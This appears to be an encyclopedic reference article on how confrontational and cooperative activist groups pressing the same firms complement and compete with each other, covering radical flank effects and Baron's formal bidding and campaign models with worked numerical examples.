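# Division of labor and competition among activist groups that target the same firms

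## Why several activist groups press the same firm

Companies often face several activist groups at once, and the groups use different approaches. Staples, the American office supplies chain, bought paper from Asia Pulp & Paper, a supplier that critics accused of clearing forests in Indonesia. Staples stopped buying the paper, then resumed after the supplier pledged to preserve forest, and it agreed to work with Greenpeace on monitoring the pledge. Meanwhile, the Rainforest Action Network (RAN), an environmental group known for aggressive campaigns against business, criticized Staples over the same issue, urged consumers to write to its chief executive and staged protests at its stores. In *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*, Baron, Neale and Rao (2016) use the case to argue that RAN's pressure made Greenpeace a more appealing partner and so strengthened Greenpeace in its dealings with Staples.

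Economists and sociologists have worked mostly separately on cases where several activist groups press the same firm. Both ask whether the groups' efforts add up, and when one group's work undermines another's.

### Private politics and the campaign

Economists call this setting private politics, a term from Baron (2003), *Private Politics*. It covers conflicts that people try to settle without relying on law or government. Activists press the firm directly instead of asking a legislature, an agency or a court to compel it, which is the older route of public politics. Many groups use both. Thomas Lyon of the University of Michigan, writing in *Resources*, dates American environmental groups' turn toward companies to the Republican capture of the House of Representatives in 1994, which made new legislation harder to win. He also gives the main reservation about this shift, which is that a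 regulation binds every firm in an industry, so where effective regulation is within reach, deals with a few companies may only weaken the political will for it.

The unit of private politics is the campaign. *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier 2005) describes a campaign as a demand, a reward if the firm meets it, and a harm if the firm refuses. The reward may be public praise, a seal of approval or a credible promise to leave the firm alone. The harm may be a boycott, demonstrations, disruption of operations or criticism of individual executives. RAN avoids the word "boycott" because it concluded that it could seldom prove to a company that sales had fallen. It targets the company's reputation and brand instead.

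Baron and Diermeier write the firm's decision as an inequality. Let π(x₀) be the firm's profit under its present practices, π(x_D) its lower profit if it meets the demand, r the reward and h the harm. The firm concedes if

π(x_D) + r ≥ π(x₀) − h.

Suppose a retailer earns 100 now. If it concedes to an activist group, it earns 70 plus 10 from the group's endorsement, for a total of 80. If it refuses, the group's campaign costs it 25, leaving 75. The retailer therefore concedes, but it would have preferred that no group had targeted it, which is why Baron and Diermeier compare a campaign to extortion.

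The threat works only because the harm depends on whether the firm concedes. If the group attacked the retailer either way, the retailer would have 55 if it conceded and 75 if it refused, so it would refuse. The firm must therefore believe both that the group will carry out its threat if refused and that it will stop if the firm concedes. Lyon doubts that the group will stop in many cases. A group has reason to keep its word only if the firm's improvements have made the firm a less attractive target than others, and a firm that has shown it is willing to change may face another demand.

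### Why groups specialize, and why they converge

The reward and the harm in the inequality can come from different groups, and in practice many groups specialize. Baron and Diermeier expect rewards to take more of an activist's resources than threats do, because a group that grants a seal may have to keep checking that the company deserves it. An endorsement also puts the endorser's name at risk. The Sierra Club drew widespread criticism for its partnership with Clorox on a line of cleaning products, partly because the club received 5 percent of the revenue.

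A confrontational group threatens a firm with a harmful campaign unless the firm changes. A cooperative group offers expertise, endorsement or partnership in return for change. Lyon calls them the "bad cop" and the "good cop". In an engagement, a firm works with a cooperative group and changes its practices under an agreement. For example, the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) worked with McDonald's to get rid of its Styrofoam clamshell boxes. In self-regulation, a firm changes on its own initiative, often to head off a campaign.

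A group takes these roles toward a particular firm and can change them. Greenpeace was the cooperative group in the Staples case, but it ran a confrontational campaign that got Kimberly-Clark to stop making tissue from virgin boreal forest. Companies still notice differences in groups' general reputations. Baron and colleagues report a survey by the trade publisher GreenBiz in which a panel of 3,200 firms rated activist groups on influence and credibility. The survey classed the EDF, the Nature Conservancy and the World Wildlife Fund as "Trusted Partners" and RAN among "The Uninvited", although RAN's credibility rating was at the median. Greenpeace fell in between.

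Several groups tend to target the same company because the features that make it a good target for one group make it a good target for others. In its campaign on old-growth timber, for example, RAN went after the logging companies' customers because the companies themselves had no public profile. It began with Home Depot because that chain was the largest and fastest growing in its industry and had a strong brand. Concentrating on one firm also makes it easier for supporters to take part, since a motorist can easily avoid one brand of gasoline but can hardly avoid all gasoline. Rivals may also follow a firm that concedes, either because they fear being targeted next or because the firm wants them to bear the same costs. After Citigroup conceded to RAN on its lending for environmentally damaging projects, its chief executive offered to call the two banks next on RAN's list and urge them to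 make similar changes, and RAN accepted.

A big company also draws objections on more than one issue. Wal-Mart began working with the EDF in 2005 to reduce its environmental footprint, and Baron and colleagues think this partly protected it from confrontational campaigns. The protection did not extend to labor issues, and union-backed groups kept campaigning against the company's stance on unions. Working with one group also does not necessarily stop the harshest groups from targeting a company over the same issue. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) was still working with McDonald's on animal welfare when the Animal Rights Militia, an extremist group, attacked two of the chain's California restaurants in 2004.

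### How far the demands go and how harsh the tactics are

Writers on activism use "radical" to describe both a group's demands and its tactics, which causes much confusion. Here, "moderate" and "radical" describe how far a group's demands go, while "cooperative" and "confrontational" describe its tactics. Confrontational tactics range from letter-writing drives to arson.

RAN's campaign against Home Depot was confrontational and lasted two years, but its demand was limited. The company agreed in 1999 to phase out wood from endangered forests by 2002, and it went on selling lumber. An experiment separates tactics from demands more clearly. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) described fictitious animal rights groups and varied their agendas and tactics independently. One agenda asked for better conditions on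 factory farms and for people to eat less meat, while the other sought to end all use of animals for food. The tactics were either peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocking traffic, dumping animal blood and entrails on streets and delivery trucks, and in some cases calling for violence against farmers. Some participants therefore read about a group that had modest aims but used very harsh methods, and others about a group that wanted to abolish meat but held teach-ins.

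Real activist groups seldom differ only in their goals or only in their tactics, so Simpson and colleagues had to invent groups that did. The distinction between goals and tactics also matters for reading the economic work. In the model of Baron and colleagues, both activist groups want firms to give internet users strong privacy protection, and they differ only in method. Baron and colleagues call one of them radical because of its tactics.

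### The radical flank effect

Sociological work on the subject began with movements that pressed governments. In 1975 the political scientist Jo Freeman described the more revolutionary groups in the American women's movement as a radical flank that could make other feminists look respectable by comparison. The sociologist Herbert Haines made the idea a research subject with his work on the civil rights movement. A radical flank effect is the effect, positive or negative, of a more radical group on a moderate group's success. Haines's encyclopedia entry *Radical Flank Effects* defines radicalism by how legitimate outside audiences find a group's objectives, rhetoric and tactics, so the label depends on who is watching and when. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a moderate group in his study, had once been considered radical.

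Haines argued against a common belief that militant Black organizations had set back the civil rights cause by provoking white hostility. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990), a review of his book, summarizes his case. Most of his evidence concerns the outside money that moderate organizations received, but he also pointed to legislation. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 during a racial crisis, and the laws met longstanding NAACP demands. In his view, officials chose moderate demands over radical ones. The timing is consistent with this view, but moderate organizations were also pressing hard in those years, so the timing does not show how much the militants contributed.

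Chenoweth and Schock (2015), who study nonviolent campaigns against governments, list three ways, drawn from earlier work, that radicals could help moderates: the moderates come to seem less threatening to elites, outsiders give them more support, or the radicals create a crisis that the authorities resolve in the moderates' favor. Radicals hurt moderates mainly by association. People may extend their dislike of one faction's conduct to the whole movement, and opponents have good reason to encourage this. Simpson and colleagues connect the two effects to an old distinction in psychology between judging a thing by contrast with its neighbor and judging it as the same kind of thing. A moderate group can try to make the positive effect more likely by publicly disowning the radicals.

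In private politics, a firm can choose an activist group as its partner and compete with other firms for that partnership, which the sociological work had less occasion to study. Baron and colleagues therefore distinguish two forms of the radical flank effect. In one, the presence of a radical group lets the moderate group extract more from the firm. In the other, the moderate group becomes more appealing as the radical group seems more extreme. The two often occur together, as they may have at Staples, but either can occur alone. A company that fears a damaging campaign may make large concessions to work with a group it likes no better than before, and a moderate group may rise in public esteem without winning any further change in what the company does.

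Cooperative groups can extract more from a firm when working with them protects it from confrontational groups. Firms that want this protection compete for an engagement by offering larger changes, and they offer more when the threat is stronger. The formal bargaining model derives how much more. The cooperative group benefits from the threat without contributing to it, which is called a threat externality.

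### What the groups compete for

Groups with a common cause compete for donors, credit and targets, even if confrontation helps cooperation in this way.

Money is the clearest reason. Baron and Diermeier describe a market in which activist groups compete for donors and volunteers, and sympathizers can enjoy a campaign's results without contributing. Carrying out a threat attracts the news media, which can help raise funds, so a group may have a financial reason to fight when it could settle. Groups also try to look different from one another to win members and funding, as Lyon discusses in *Good Cop/Bad Cop*, a volume he edited with contributions from RAN, Greenpeace and the EDF. Some donors fund several competing groups. In 2013 the Tides Foundation, which collects donations and distributes them among activist groups, gave $97,000 to RAN and more than $100,000 each to Greenpeace and the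 EDF. Such a donor can move money to wherever it accomplishes the most, including from cooperative groups to confrontational ones.

Credit is the public and donor recognition that a group receives for a concession. It is scarce because a company's policy change is usually announced once but has several possible causes. At Staples, an observer could credit the monitoring agreement to Greenpeace's expertise or to RAN's protests, and supporters of both groups would like to know which was responsible. How much credit matters to a group depends on its objective. A group with an own objective values only the concessions it wins itself, while a group with an aggregate objective values those won by all the groups together. A group with an aggregate objective therefore has a reason to help pay for another group's campaign even if it receives no credit.

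Activist groups can also run short of suitable targets. A cooperative group may have the staff to work with only one firm in an industry, as the World Wildlife Fund does in its Climate Savers program on greenhouse gases. A confrontational group can lose a promising target when another group engages with it first. If the company has signed a mild agreement with a respected partner, a campaign for something stronger looks unreasonable to the public, so the firm has protected itself with a small concession.

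A confrontational group can also harm a cooperative one. Suppose the cooperative group offers the invented retailer an endorsement while the confrontational group threatens to picket. If the confrontational group intends to picket regardless of any agreement, the retailer is again comparing 55 with 75 and has no reason to sign. The cooperative group's engagement then fails because of an ally that wanted the same reform, or more of it. A confrontational group that backs off too easily also does harm, because firms then have little to fear and offer little. A useful threat is therefore severe but can be called off, which may be hard for two independent organizations to arrange when they have different donors and different ideas of a sufficient concession.

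### What each kind of evidence can show

The belief that radicals help moderates is widespread but has been little tested. Olzak and Ryo, in *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement*, complain that sociologists often assert that a movement benefits from having a variety of organizations but rarely test the claim. Formal models show what would follow if groups and firms had certain aims and information, but not whether they do. Experiments can isolate a cause, but in a simplified setting. Participants in the study by Baron and colleagues earned between $1.00 and $1.50 for a few minutes in the role of an activist or a firm, and the researchers present the exercise as a way to measure their assumptions about behavior, not as a test of the theory. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that showing people two groups in quick succession may make them more likely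 to contrast the groups than to associate them.

Statistical studies use data on real organizations and money, but they have trouble establishing which way causation runs. A faction may turn to harsher tactics because a moderate rival is already gaining support, and the radicals will then appear to have caused the moderates' success. Case histories can establish the order of events and sometimes the reasons people gave for their decisions, as with the Citigroup telephone calls. But they suffer from selection bias, because historians write more about campaigns that won a famous concession than about those the company outlasted.

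## Models of a confrontational and a cooperative group facing the same firms

A firm concedes to a campaign when the reward for conceding plus the harm avoided exceeds the cost of the change. Economists first used this condition to work out how much a single group that both threatens and rewards firms can obtain from them, and later applied it to a confrontational group and a cooperative group that face the same firms.

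### One group that both threatens and rewards

Baron and Diermeier assume that an activist group cannot be sure how a firm will react. With probability p the firm is responsive, and concedes whenever that is the cheaper course. Otherwise it refuses on principle. The group's expected payoff is

p[v(x_D) − c(r)] + (1 − p)[v(x₀) − g(h)],

where v is the value of the firm's practices to the group, c(r) is the cost of providing the reward and g(h) is the cost of inflicting the harm. The group pays for the reward only if the firm concedes, and for the harm only if the firm refuses. Threats are therefore cheap against firms that will probably give in. If both costs rise with the square of the amount, so that c(r) = mr² and g(h) = nh², the best campaign has

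r/h = (1 − p)n / (pm).

With equal costs (m = n) and p = 0.8, the group threatens four times as much harm as it offers in reward. Because groups look for responsive firms, Baron and Diermeier expect most campaigns to rely on threats. They add that rewards alone would make an industry more profitable and could draw investment into the practice the group opposes.

This model does not explain why groups specialize. The first small amounts of reward and harm take almost no resources, so in the model the best campaign always contains some of each. Yet RAN offers companies little except an end to its campaign, and the EDF is known for partnerships. The reason must lie in differences between organizations, and Baron and Diermeier mention several in passing. Some people do not mind arrest, or enjoy confrontation, so they can inflict harm more easily. Some donors will support the Nature Conservancy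 but not RAN or Greenpeace. RAN doubts that its praise would help a company. Two organizations with different strengths may therefore be able to offer a firm a larger reward and threaten it with more harm than either could alone.

Glachant and Moineville (2012), in *The Informational Role of Non-Governmental Organizations to Induce Self-Regulation*, explain specialization differently. In their model, a group affects firms only by informing the public, which wants to reward firms that regulate themselves but cannot tell which ones do. The group divides a limited budget between praising good firms and exposing bad ones. If the budget is small, few firms improve, and the public thinks poorly of any firm it has heard nothing about. Exposure then does a firm little harm, while praise helps it a lot, so the group should spend everything on praise. If the budget is large, most firms improve, and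 the public gives a firm it has heard nothing about the benefit of the doubt. Firms then have a good reputation to lose, so the group should spend everything on exposure. The group should switch from praise to exposure once its budget is large enough to catch two-thirds of the firms that have done nothing.

When Glachant and Moineville add more groups with equal budgets to their model, all the groups choose the same strategy. A mixture of praise and exposure produces less self-regulation than at least one of the pure strategies, so some group would gain by switching. With two or more groups, universal praise is always an equilibrium, so the groups can get stuck there even when universal exposure would achieve more. Real movements contain both confrontational and cooperative groups, which suggests that differences in staff, donors and reputation matter.

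Baron and colleagues note that Greenpeace tries both to confront firms and to cooperate with them, and they doubt that this has any advantage over leaving the roles to separate organizations. At least one advantage is that a group in both roles can promise not to harm a firm that reforms, because it controls whether that harm occurs. A cooperative group working alongside an independent confrontational group does not have that control.

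### Which firm ends up with which group

Baron (2012), in *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics*, modeled a confrontational group and a separate cooperative group facing two kinds of firm, profit-maximizing and socially responsible. Which firm each group chooses depends on whether the firms would accept the confrontational group's demand. If they would reject it, the cooperative group partners with a socially responsible firm, and the confrontational group campaigns against a profit-maximizing one. If the confrontational group's threat is strong enough that the firms would accept, the cooperative group has no preference about which firm it works with.

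A small example, which is not Baron's own, shows how this can happen. Suppose the confrontational group demands 45 units of reform. Each unit costs the profit-maximizing firm 1 and the responsible firm only 0.75, because the responsible firm sees some value in the reform. The example ignores any endorsement. If the threatened harm is 30, both firms would rather endure the campaign than meet the demand, which would cost them 45 and 33.75. To avoid the campaign, each firm will offer the cooperative group reform that costs it up to 30. That is 30 units from the profit-maximizing firm and 40 from the responsible one, so the cooperative group takes the responsible firm's offer. If the threatened harm is 50 instead, both firms would give in to the confrontational group, so a firm that fails to find a partner would have to make 45 units of reform. Each firm will therefore offer the cooperative group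 up to 45 units, and the two offers are equal.

Baron predicts that where campaigns take place, confrontational groups face profit-maximizing firms and cooperative groups work with responsible ones. This sorting makes data on real companies harder to interpret. If firms with cooperative partners have better records, the partnerships may have improved those records, or the groups may have picked firms that were better to begin with. Researchers who count campaigns will also miss threats strong enough to make a firm give in at once, because no campaign follows.

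### How firms bid for a partner

Baron and colleagues turned this setting into a simpler game, partly to use it in an experiment. Two firms, Adcom and Tracker, sell advertising with a technology that identifies individual internet users. PrivacyPlus, the cooperative group, can endorse a firm's privacy policy but has the capacity to work with only one firm. Stryker is the confrontational group. Each firm could earn 100 from its technology. Adcom has already given up 10 of this through a basic privacy policy and cannot get it back, so the two firms face the same choices from here on. The strength of a privacy policy is the revenue a firm gives up by adopting it.

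The game has four steps:

1. PrivacyPlus decides how much to contribute to Stryker's campaign. In another version, Stryker asks PrivacyPlus for a sum.
2. The firms, knowing how much harm Stryker can do, simultaneously offer PrivacyPlus privacy policies.
3. PrivacyPlus chooses one firm, which adopts the policy it offered and receives the endorsement.
4. Stryker campaigns against the other firm, which gives in and adopts a policy that costs it as much as the harm.

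The endorsement is worth r = 20 in extra revenue, and without any contribution from PrivacyPlus the harm is h = 30. A firm that wins with an offer of x comes out ahead by r − x, usually a negative number. A firm that loses comes out at −h. Winning is better as long as

r − x > −h, or x < r + h.

Suppose Tracker offers 40. If Adcom offers 41, it wins the partnership with PrivacyPlus and loses 21 overall, instead of the 30 it would lose as Stryker's target. Tracker then does better by offering more than 41, and the offers climb until they reach r + h = 50. At that point a firm loses 30 whether it wins or not, and neither gains by changing its offer. Tracker, for example, ends with 100 + 20 − 50 = 70 as the partner of PrivacyPlus or 100 − 30 = 70 as the target of Stryker.

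PrivacyPlus obtains a policy of 50 without threatening anyone. If Stryker did not exist, the firms would offer only 20, the value of the endorsement. The other 30 is the threat externality, which grows one for one with the harm.

The firms bid this much because they compete. If they agreed to offer only 10 each, and PrivacyPlus chose at random, each would have an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 30, for an average loss of 10 instead of a certain loss of 30. But either firm could then win by offering 11, so they would need a way to enforce the agreement. Industries do sometimes act together under pressure. Baron and colleagues cite the American timber companies. When activists pressed them to adopt the standards of the Forest Stewardship Council, their trade association led them in setting up their own, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative.

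A confrontational group can set off a contest of this kind by itself. In one version of Baron and Diermeier's model, a group can afford a campaign against only one of two firms. Each firm improves its practices in the hope of sending the group to the other, until the improvements cost it as much as the campaign would. If a campaign would cost a firm 30, each firm contributes 30 in reform, for a total of 60. The game with PrivacyPlus yields 80, with 50 from the partner and 30 from the target. The extra 20 is the value of the endorsement, which suggests that a cooperative group can add only modestly to total reform even when its partnership looks like the larger success.

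### When firms do not know whom the group prefers

A firm in this game knows that the larger offer wins. In practice a cooperative group may prefer one company for its record or its people, and companies deal with such groups too seldom to know their preferences well. Baron and colleagues represent the preference as a bonus b that PrivacyPlus adds to Adcom's offer. The firms know only that b is equally likely to take any value between a lower limit L and an upper limit U. If L is negative, the preference may turn out to favor Tracker. PrivacyPlus picks Adcom if x_A + b is at least x_T, which happens with probability

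Pr(A) = (U − x_T + x_A) / (U − L).

Adcom now weighs two effects of raising its offer by 1. Its chance of winning rises by 1/(U − L), and winning instead of losing is worth r + h − x_A to it. On the other hand, it pays 1 more in every case where it would have won anyway, which has probability Pr(A). At the best offer the two effects balance:

r + h − x_A = U − x_T + x_A.

The same reasoning for Tracker gives r + h − x_T = x_T − x_A − L. Solving the two equations together gives

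x_A = r + h − (2U − L)/3

x_T = r + h − (U − 2L)/3.

Baron and colleagues illustrate this with L = −2 and U = 8, so that PrivacyPlus favors Adcom by 3 on average. Adcom then offers 6 less than r + h, and Tracker offers 4 less. With a reward of 20 and a harm of 30, the offers are 44 and 46, and Adcom wins 60 percent of the time despite offering less. Even a group with no average preference gets smaller offers. If L = −5 and U = 5, both firms offer 5 less than they would if they were sure that the higher offer would win. A cooperative group that wants large concessions therefore has reason to make its criteria clear. The uncertainty does not weaken the threat externality, because each extra unit of harm still adds one unit to both offers.

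The confrontational group may also favor one of the firms and threaten it with a milder campaign. If the harms differ, each firm's offer rises by two-thirds of any increase in its own harm and by one-third of any increase in its rival's. A firm must raise its offer when its rival faces a worse threat, because the rival will offer more. If Stryker threatens Adcom with 30 and Tracker with 45, and b can lie anywhere between −10 and 10, Adcom offers 45 and Tracker 50, and Tracker wins the partnership three times out of four. Adcom still does better on average, losing 28.75 against Tracker's 33.75. Favor from either group leaves a firm better off, but the cooperative group's favor makes the firm more likely to win the partnership and the confrontational group's makes it less likely.

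### Paying for another group's threat

A stronger threat raises the bids, so PrivacyPlus may want to pay for one. Stryker has only 10 to spend. In the version of the game Baron and colleagues used in their experiment, PrivacyPlus can add 10 or 20 to that. The first 10 increases the harm by 15, and the second by only 7.

| Contribution by PrivacyPlus | Stryker's spending | Harm | Winning bid | Bid less contribution | Bid plus harm, less contribution |
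|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| 10 | 20 | 45 | 65 | 55 | 100 |
| 20 | 30 | 52 | 72 | 52 | 104 |

A group with an own objective looks at the fifth column and contributes 10, because the second 10 would raise its partner's offer by only 7. A group with an aggregate objective looks at the last column, because it also counts what Stryker wins from the other firm, which equals the harm. The second 10 then brings 7 from each firm, or 14 in all, so the group contributes 20. The briefing for participants in the experiment put the cost of each 10 at 12, to reflect privacy work that PrivacyPlus would have to forgo elsewhere. Both choices stay the same at that cost.

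Baron and colleagues also derive the contribution for a general case in which spending s produces harm h = (ks)^a, where k is a scale factor and a lies between 0 and 1. A low a means returns diminish quickly. The harm figures in the table closely fit a = 1/2, since a square-root curve that starts at 30 passes through about 42 and 52.

Suppose PrivacyPlus pays a share t of Stryker's spending. Stryker then pays only 1 − t for each unit it spends, and it spends until the last unit adds exactly 1 − t of harm. If PrivacyPlus has an own objective, it chooses t to make h − ts as large as possible. A slightly larger share raises Stryker's spending, and each extra unit of spending brings PrivacyPlus 1 − t in harm and costs it t. PrivacyPlus also pays a little more toward all the spending that would have happened anyway. Writing s′ for the rate at which spending rises with t, the balance is

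(1 − 2t)s′ = s.

For this harm function s′ = s / [(1 − a)(1 − t)], so 1 − 2t = (1 − a)(1 − t), and

t = a/(1 + a).

This is always below one half. With a = 1/2 it is one third.

If PrivacyPlus has an aggregate objective, it counts the harm twice, once in its partner's offer and once in the concession Stryker wins, and subtracts all of the spending. It therefore maximizes 2h − s, which requires the last unit of spending to add half a unit of harm. Stryker stops spending where the last unit adds 1 − t, so t must be 1/2 for any value of a.

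Suppose a = 1/2 and k = 40. Without help, Stryker spends 10 and threatens a harm of 20. With a third of its costs covered, it spends 22.5 and threatens 30, and with half covered, it spends 40 and threatens 40. A single organization running both the partnership and the campaign would also threaten 40, because it would face the same problem as the group with an aggregate objective. Splitting the work between two groups that care only about their own results therefore weakens the threat by half when the cooperative group contributes nothing, and by a quarter when it covers a third of the costs. The split makes sense only if specialists can reward and threaten firms at a low enough cost to make up the difference.

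When Stryker makes the request, the result depends on whether it counts the cost to PrivacyPlus, and Baron and colleagues assume that it does. If Stryker has an own objective, it then asks for nothing, because it already spends the amount that is best for it at full cost. If it has an aggregate objective, it asks PrivacyPlus to pay half. All of these results also require the groups to notice that the threat raises the bids. Baron and colleagues treat this awareness as a separate assumption, because a cooperative group that credits its success entirely to its own work has no reason to contribute. Outside donors who support both groups can make the same transfer on their behalf.

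### Whether the shield holds

Firms make all these bids on the assumption that Stryker will leave PrivacyPlus's partner alone, but nothing in Stryker's payoff gives it a reason to. A second campaign, against the partner, would cost 10 and could win a concession of 30, as the first one did. If firms learned from this that an engagement offers no protection, they would offer less the next time, but PrivacyPlus would bear that loss. If Stryker had an own objective, it would not care. If it had an aggregate objective, it would have some reason to hold back, because the threat alone raises the partner's bid and a second campaign costs money.

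PrivacyPlus cannot make up for this with a promise. It can keep its own word and withdraw its endorsement from a firm that breaks the agreement, but Stryker is not a party to that agreement. Even agreements between a firm and the group that campaigned against it are hard to enforce. Baron and Diermeier report that RAN wanted legally enforceable settlements but that no company would accept one. Its agreement with Citigroup relied on regular reports from the bank and on a promise by each side to warn the other before criticizing it or departing from its policy. Such an agreement holds because each side can retaliate. Money might give PrivacyPlus some influence over Stryker, but in the game it contributes at the start, before the firms make their offers, so it has nothing left to withhold when Stryker chooses its target.

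The following extension is this reference's own and not part of the published model. Suppose the shield holds with probability q and the partner suffers the full harm h when it fails. The winning firm then expects r − x − (1 − q)h, and the losing firm still gets −h. The two are equal when

x = r + qh.

With an endorsement worth r = 20 and a harm of h = 45, the bid is the original 65 if the shield is perfect, 42.5 if q = 0.5, and 20, the value of the endorsement alone, if q = 0. An unreliable shield also discourages the cooperative group from paying for the threat. A contribution of 10 raises the harm from 30 to 45, which adds 15q to the bid, so the increase covers the contribution only if q is above two-thirds. At q = 0.5, contributions of 0, 10 and 20 leave PrivacyPlus with 35, 32.5 and 26, so it contributes nothing if it pursues its own objective.

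Total reform need not fall. If the partner concedes a further h whenever the shield fails, the expected reform from the two firms together is r + qh + (1 − q)h + h, or r + 2h, for any q. Stryker gains what PrivacyPlus loses, but has to pay for more campaigns. The assumption of a further concession is generous, because a company that has just made concessions for protection it did not get may be unwilling to concede again.

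A firm without a partner may also escape. If it faces a campaign with probability s₀, and a firm with a partner faces one with probability s₁, the bid becomes

x = r + (s₀ − s₁)h.

Only the difference between the two risks affects the bid. If an engagement cuts the chance of a campaign from 60 percent to 20 percent, the bid is 38. If Stryker is equally likely to attack either firm, the bid is 20, however high that likelihood is.

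The difference can even be negative, because an engagement can make a campaign more likely. If it raised the chance of a campaign from 30 to 50 percent, a firm would offer only 11 for an endorsement worth 20. In another part of Baron and Diermeier's model, a firm can be hard or soft, and making concessions reveals that it is probably soft. Activists then threaten it with more harm and demand more of it. Baron and Diermeier say that Starbucks first made concessions to moderate groups and that more radical groups then targeted it. Global Exchange, a relatively radical group, pressed it to sell fair trade coffee partly because the company had advertised its social responsibility.

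There is some reason to think that engagements usually lower the risk. In *Ripple effects*, a study of 136 environmental groups' contentious and cooperative dealings with firms, Odziemkowska and McDonnell (2024) argue that an engagement also calms groups other than the firm's partner, through the partner's ties to them and their shared identity. On this account, s₁ falls without anyone making a promise. The effect should be strongest among groups close to the partner, and the harshest groups are often not close to it. Similarly, Baron and colleagues expect the more moderate confrontational groups to back off from a firm with a partner, while the more radical ones may not.

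The threat comes first from existing confrontational groups, but Baron and Diermeier point out that new groups can enter activism easily, and each of them may also ignore the engagement. If five independent groups would each respect it with probability 0.9, the chance that all of them do is about 0.59. With a harm of 45 from any breach, the bid drops from 65 to about 47. In the game with one Stryker, more money for confrontation always raises the bids, but money that brings in new groups can lower them.

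### What the bidding game leaves out

In the game, the value of the endorsement does not depend on what Stryker does, so the model leaves out radical flank effects that work through public opinion. If people came to associate PrivacyPlus with Stryker's tactics, the endorsement would be worth less to a firm. A contribution of 10 raises the harm from 30 to 45, but if it also cut the value of the endorsement from 20 to 5, the bid would stay at 50 and PrivacyPlus would have wasted its money. If harsh tactics instead made PrivacyPlus look reasonable by contrast, the endorsement could gain value, and the bid would then rise by more than 15. The formula r + h covers both cases, but judging which is more likely requires evidence on how the public reacts.

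The target of a campaign also always gives in. Real companies sometimes fight. In RAN's campaign over bank lending, Citigroup resisted for three years and JP Morgan Chase for one, while Bank of America conceded immediately. Boise Cascade, a timber company, wrote to RAN's major donors and asked the tax authorities to withdraw the group's tax-exempt status, though this did not improve its position. Baron and Diermeier have a version of their model in which the target can resist, and the campaign succeeds with probability

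θh / (θh + f),

where f is the intensity of the resistance and θ measures public sympathy for the campaign. If each unit of resistance costs the same, the firm's best resistance grows in proportion to the harm, so a bigger threat leaves the odds unchanged. Public sympathy does improve them. A firm that expects the group to make the harshest possible demand after a victory will fight, but one that trusts the group to stick to its original terms will concede at once if it is responsive.

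Adding resistance to the bidding game lowers the bids, because a firm that can fight expects to lose less if it loses the partnership. If the odds of success are even and the firm learns the outcome quickly, its expected loss is 0.75h, including what it spends on the fight. With r = 20 and h = 45, the bid would then be 53.75 instead of 65. This calculation, too, combines the two models in a way that the original papers do not.

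PrivacyPlus's only cost in the game is its contribution to Stryker, but partnerships can also damage a group's reputation. *Corporate-NGO partnerships in CSR activities* (2014) identifies a loss of credibility and legitimacy as the main risk for groups, and traces it to their dependence on companies for money and even survival. *Bad Company* found that activist groups that had worked with the oil and gas industry before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill lost public support afterward. A cooperative group that expects such losses will want more reform from a partner before it signs, and may refuse to work with the worst firms whatever reforms they offer, including those where the gains from reform would be largest.

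In the game, PrivacyPlus can help Stryker only by contributing money to its campaign. Stryker's threat raises what PrivacyPlus obtains from its partner, but the partnership does not change how much Stryker can win from the other firm. *Of Small Steps and Big Leaps* raises the reverse question of how cooperative groups affect a confrontational group's ability to change firms, and describes it as a gap in the research. The effect could go either way. A partner firm's success might make a holdout look worse by showing the public that reform is practical, or it might persuade the public that the industry is already dealing with the problem.

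Finally, Baron and colleagues measure reform only by the revenue a firm gives up, and both groups want as much reform as possible. A costly policy that did little to protect users would therefore count as a large success. This measure also leaves out disagreement between the groups about goals. Stryker and PrivacyPlus differ only in tactics, so PrivacyPlus values anything Stryker wins. If Stryker wanted to ban the technology altogether, it would have less reason to stop when a firm adopted a stronger privacy policy, and PrivacyPlus would have less reason to help Stryker.

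## Models of competition for donors, credit and targets

In the bidding game, the confrontational group already has money, and both firms know that one of them will be its target. Real groups have to raise money, and a firm in a large industry can hope that they will target another firm. Baron (2016) models both facts in *Self-Regulation and the Market for Activism*. Citizens donate to activist groups, and the number of groups depends on these donations. Each firm decides how far to reform before it knows whether a group will target it.

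### Reforming before the targets are known

Campaigns in Baron's model are likely to succeed against soft firms but not against hard ones. A group picks a firm, examines the firm's practices, and then either accepts them or campaigns. The group cannot commit in advance to leaving a reformed firm alone, so a firm that wants to prevent a campaign must reform until a campaign would no longer be worthwhile for the group.

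Some invented figures show how this works. Ten firms face four groups, and each group picks a different firm at random, so a firm has a 40 percent chance of facing one. Each group wants 40 units of reform. A unit costs the firm 1 and is worth 1 to the group. A campaign costs the group 10 and the firm 30, and with probability v it also forces the firm to meet the full demand. Against a firm that has already made x units of reform, the group expects to gain v(40 − x). The firm therefore forestalls a campaign by reforming up to

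x = 40 − 10/v.

If it does nothing and waits, it expects to lose 0.4 × (30 + 40v), provided that a group would find it worth attacking.

| Firm | Chance that a campaign succeeds (v) | Reform that forestalls a campaign | Expected loss from waiting, four groups | Expected loss from waiting, five groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middling | 0.4 | 15 | 18.4 | 23 |
| Soft | 0.8 | 27.5 | 24.8 | 31 |

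With four groups, the middling firm makes 15 units of reform, even though it would probably not have been a target. Baron calls this leverage. If all ten firms were middling, they would make 150 units in total and no campaign would take place. If they could wait until the groups had picked their targets, only four would reform, making 60 units. The threat to each firm weakens as the number of firms grows. With a hundred middling firms and still four groups, each would expect to lose less than 2 by waiting, and none would reform.

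The soft firm prefers to risk a campaign. A campaign against it is so promising that only a very large reform would deter a group, and that reform would cost the firm more than the risk does. In Baron's model, reform also makes a campaign less likely to succeed, an effect the figures above leave out, so a soft firm that risks a campaign may still reform a little to improve its odds. This explains why campaigns happen even though every firm could prevent them. It also fits the empirical studies Baron cites, which find that activists tend to choose soft targets.

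Adding a fifth group raises each firm's risk of a campaign to 50 percent. The soft firm then finds it cheaper to forestall a campaign than to risk one, so the stronger threat leads to fewer campaigns.

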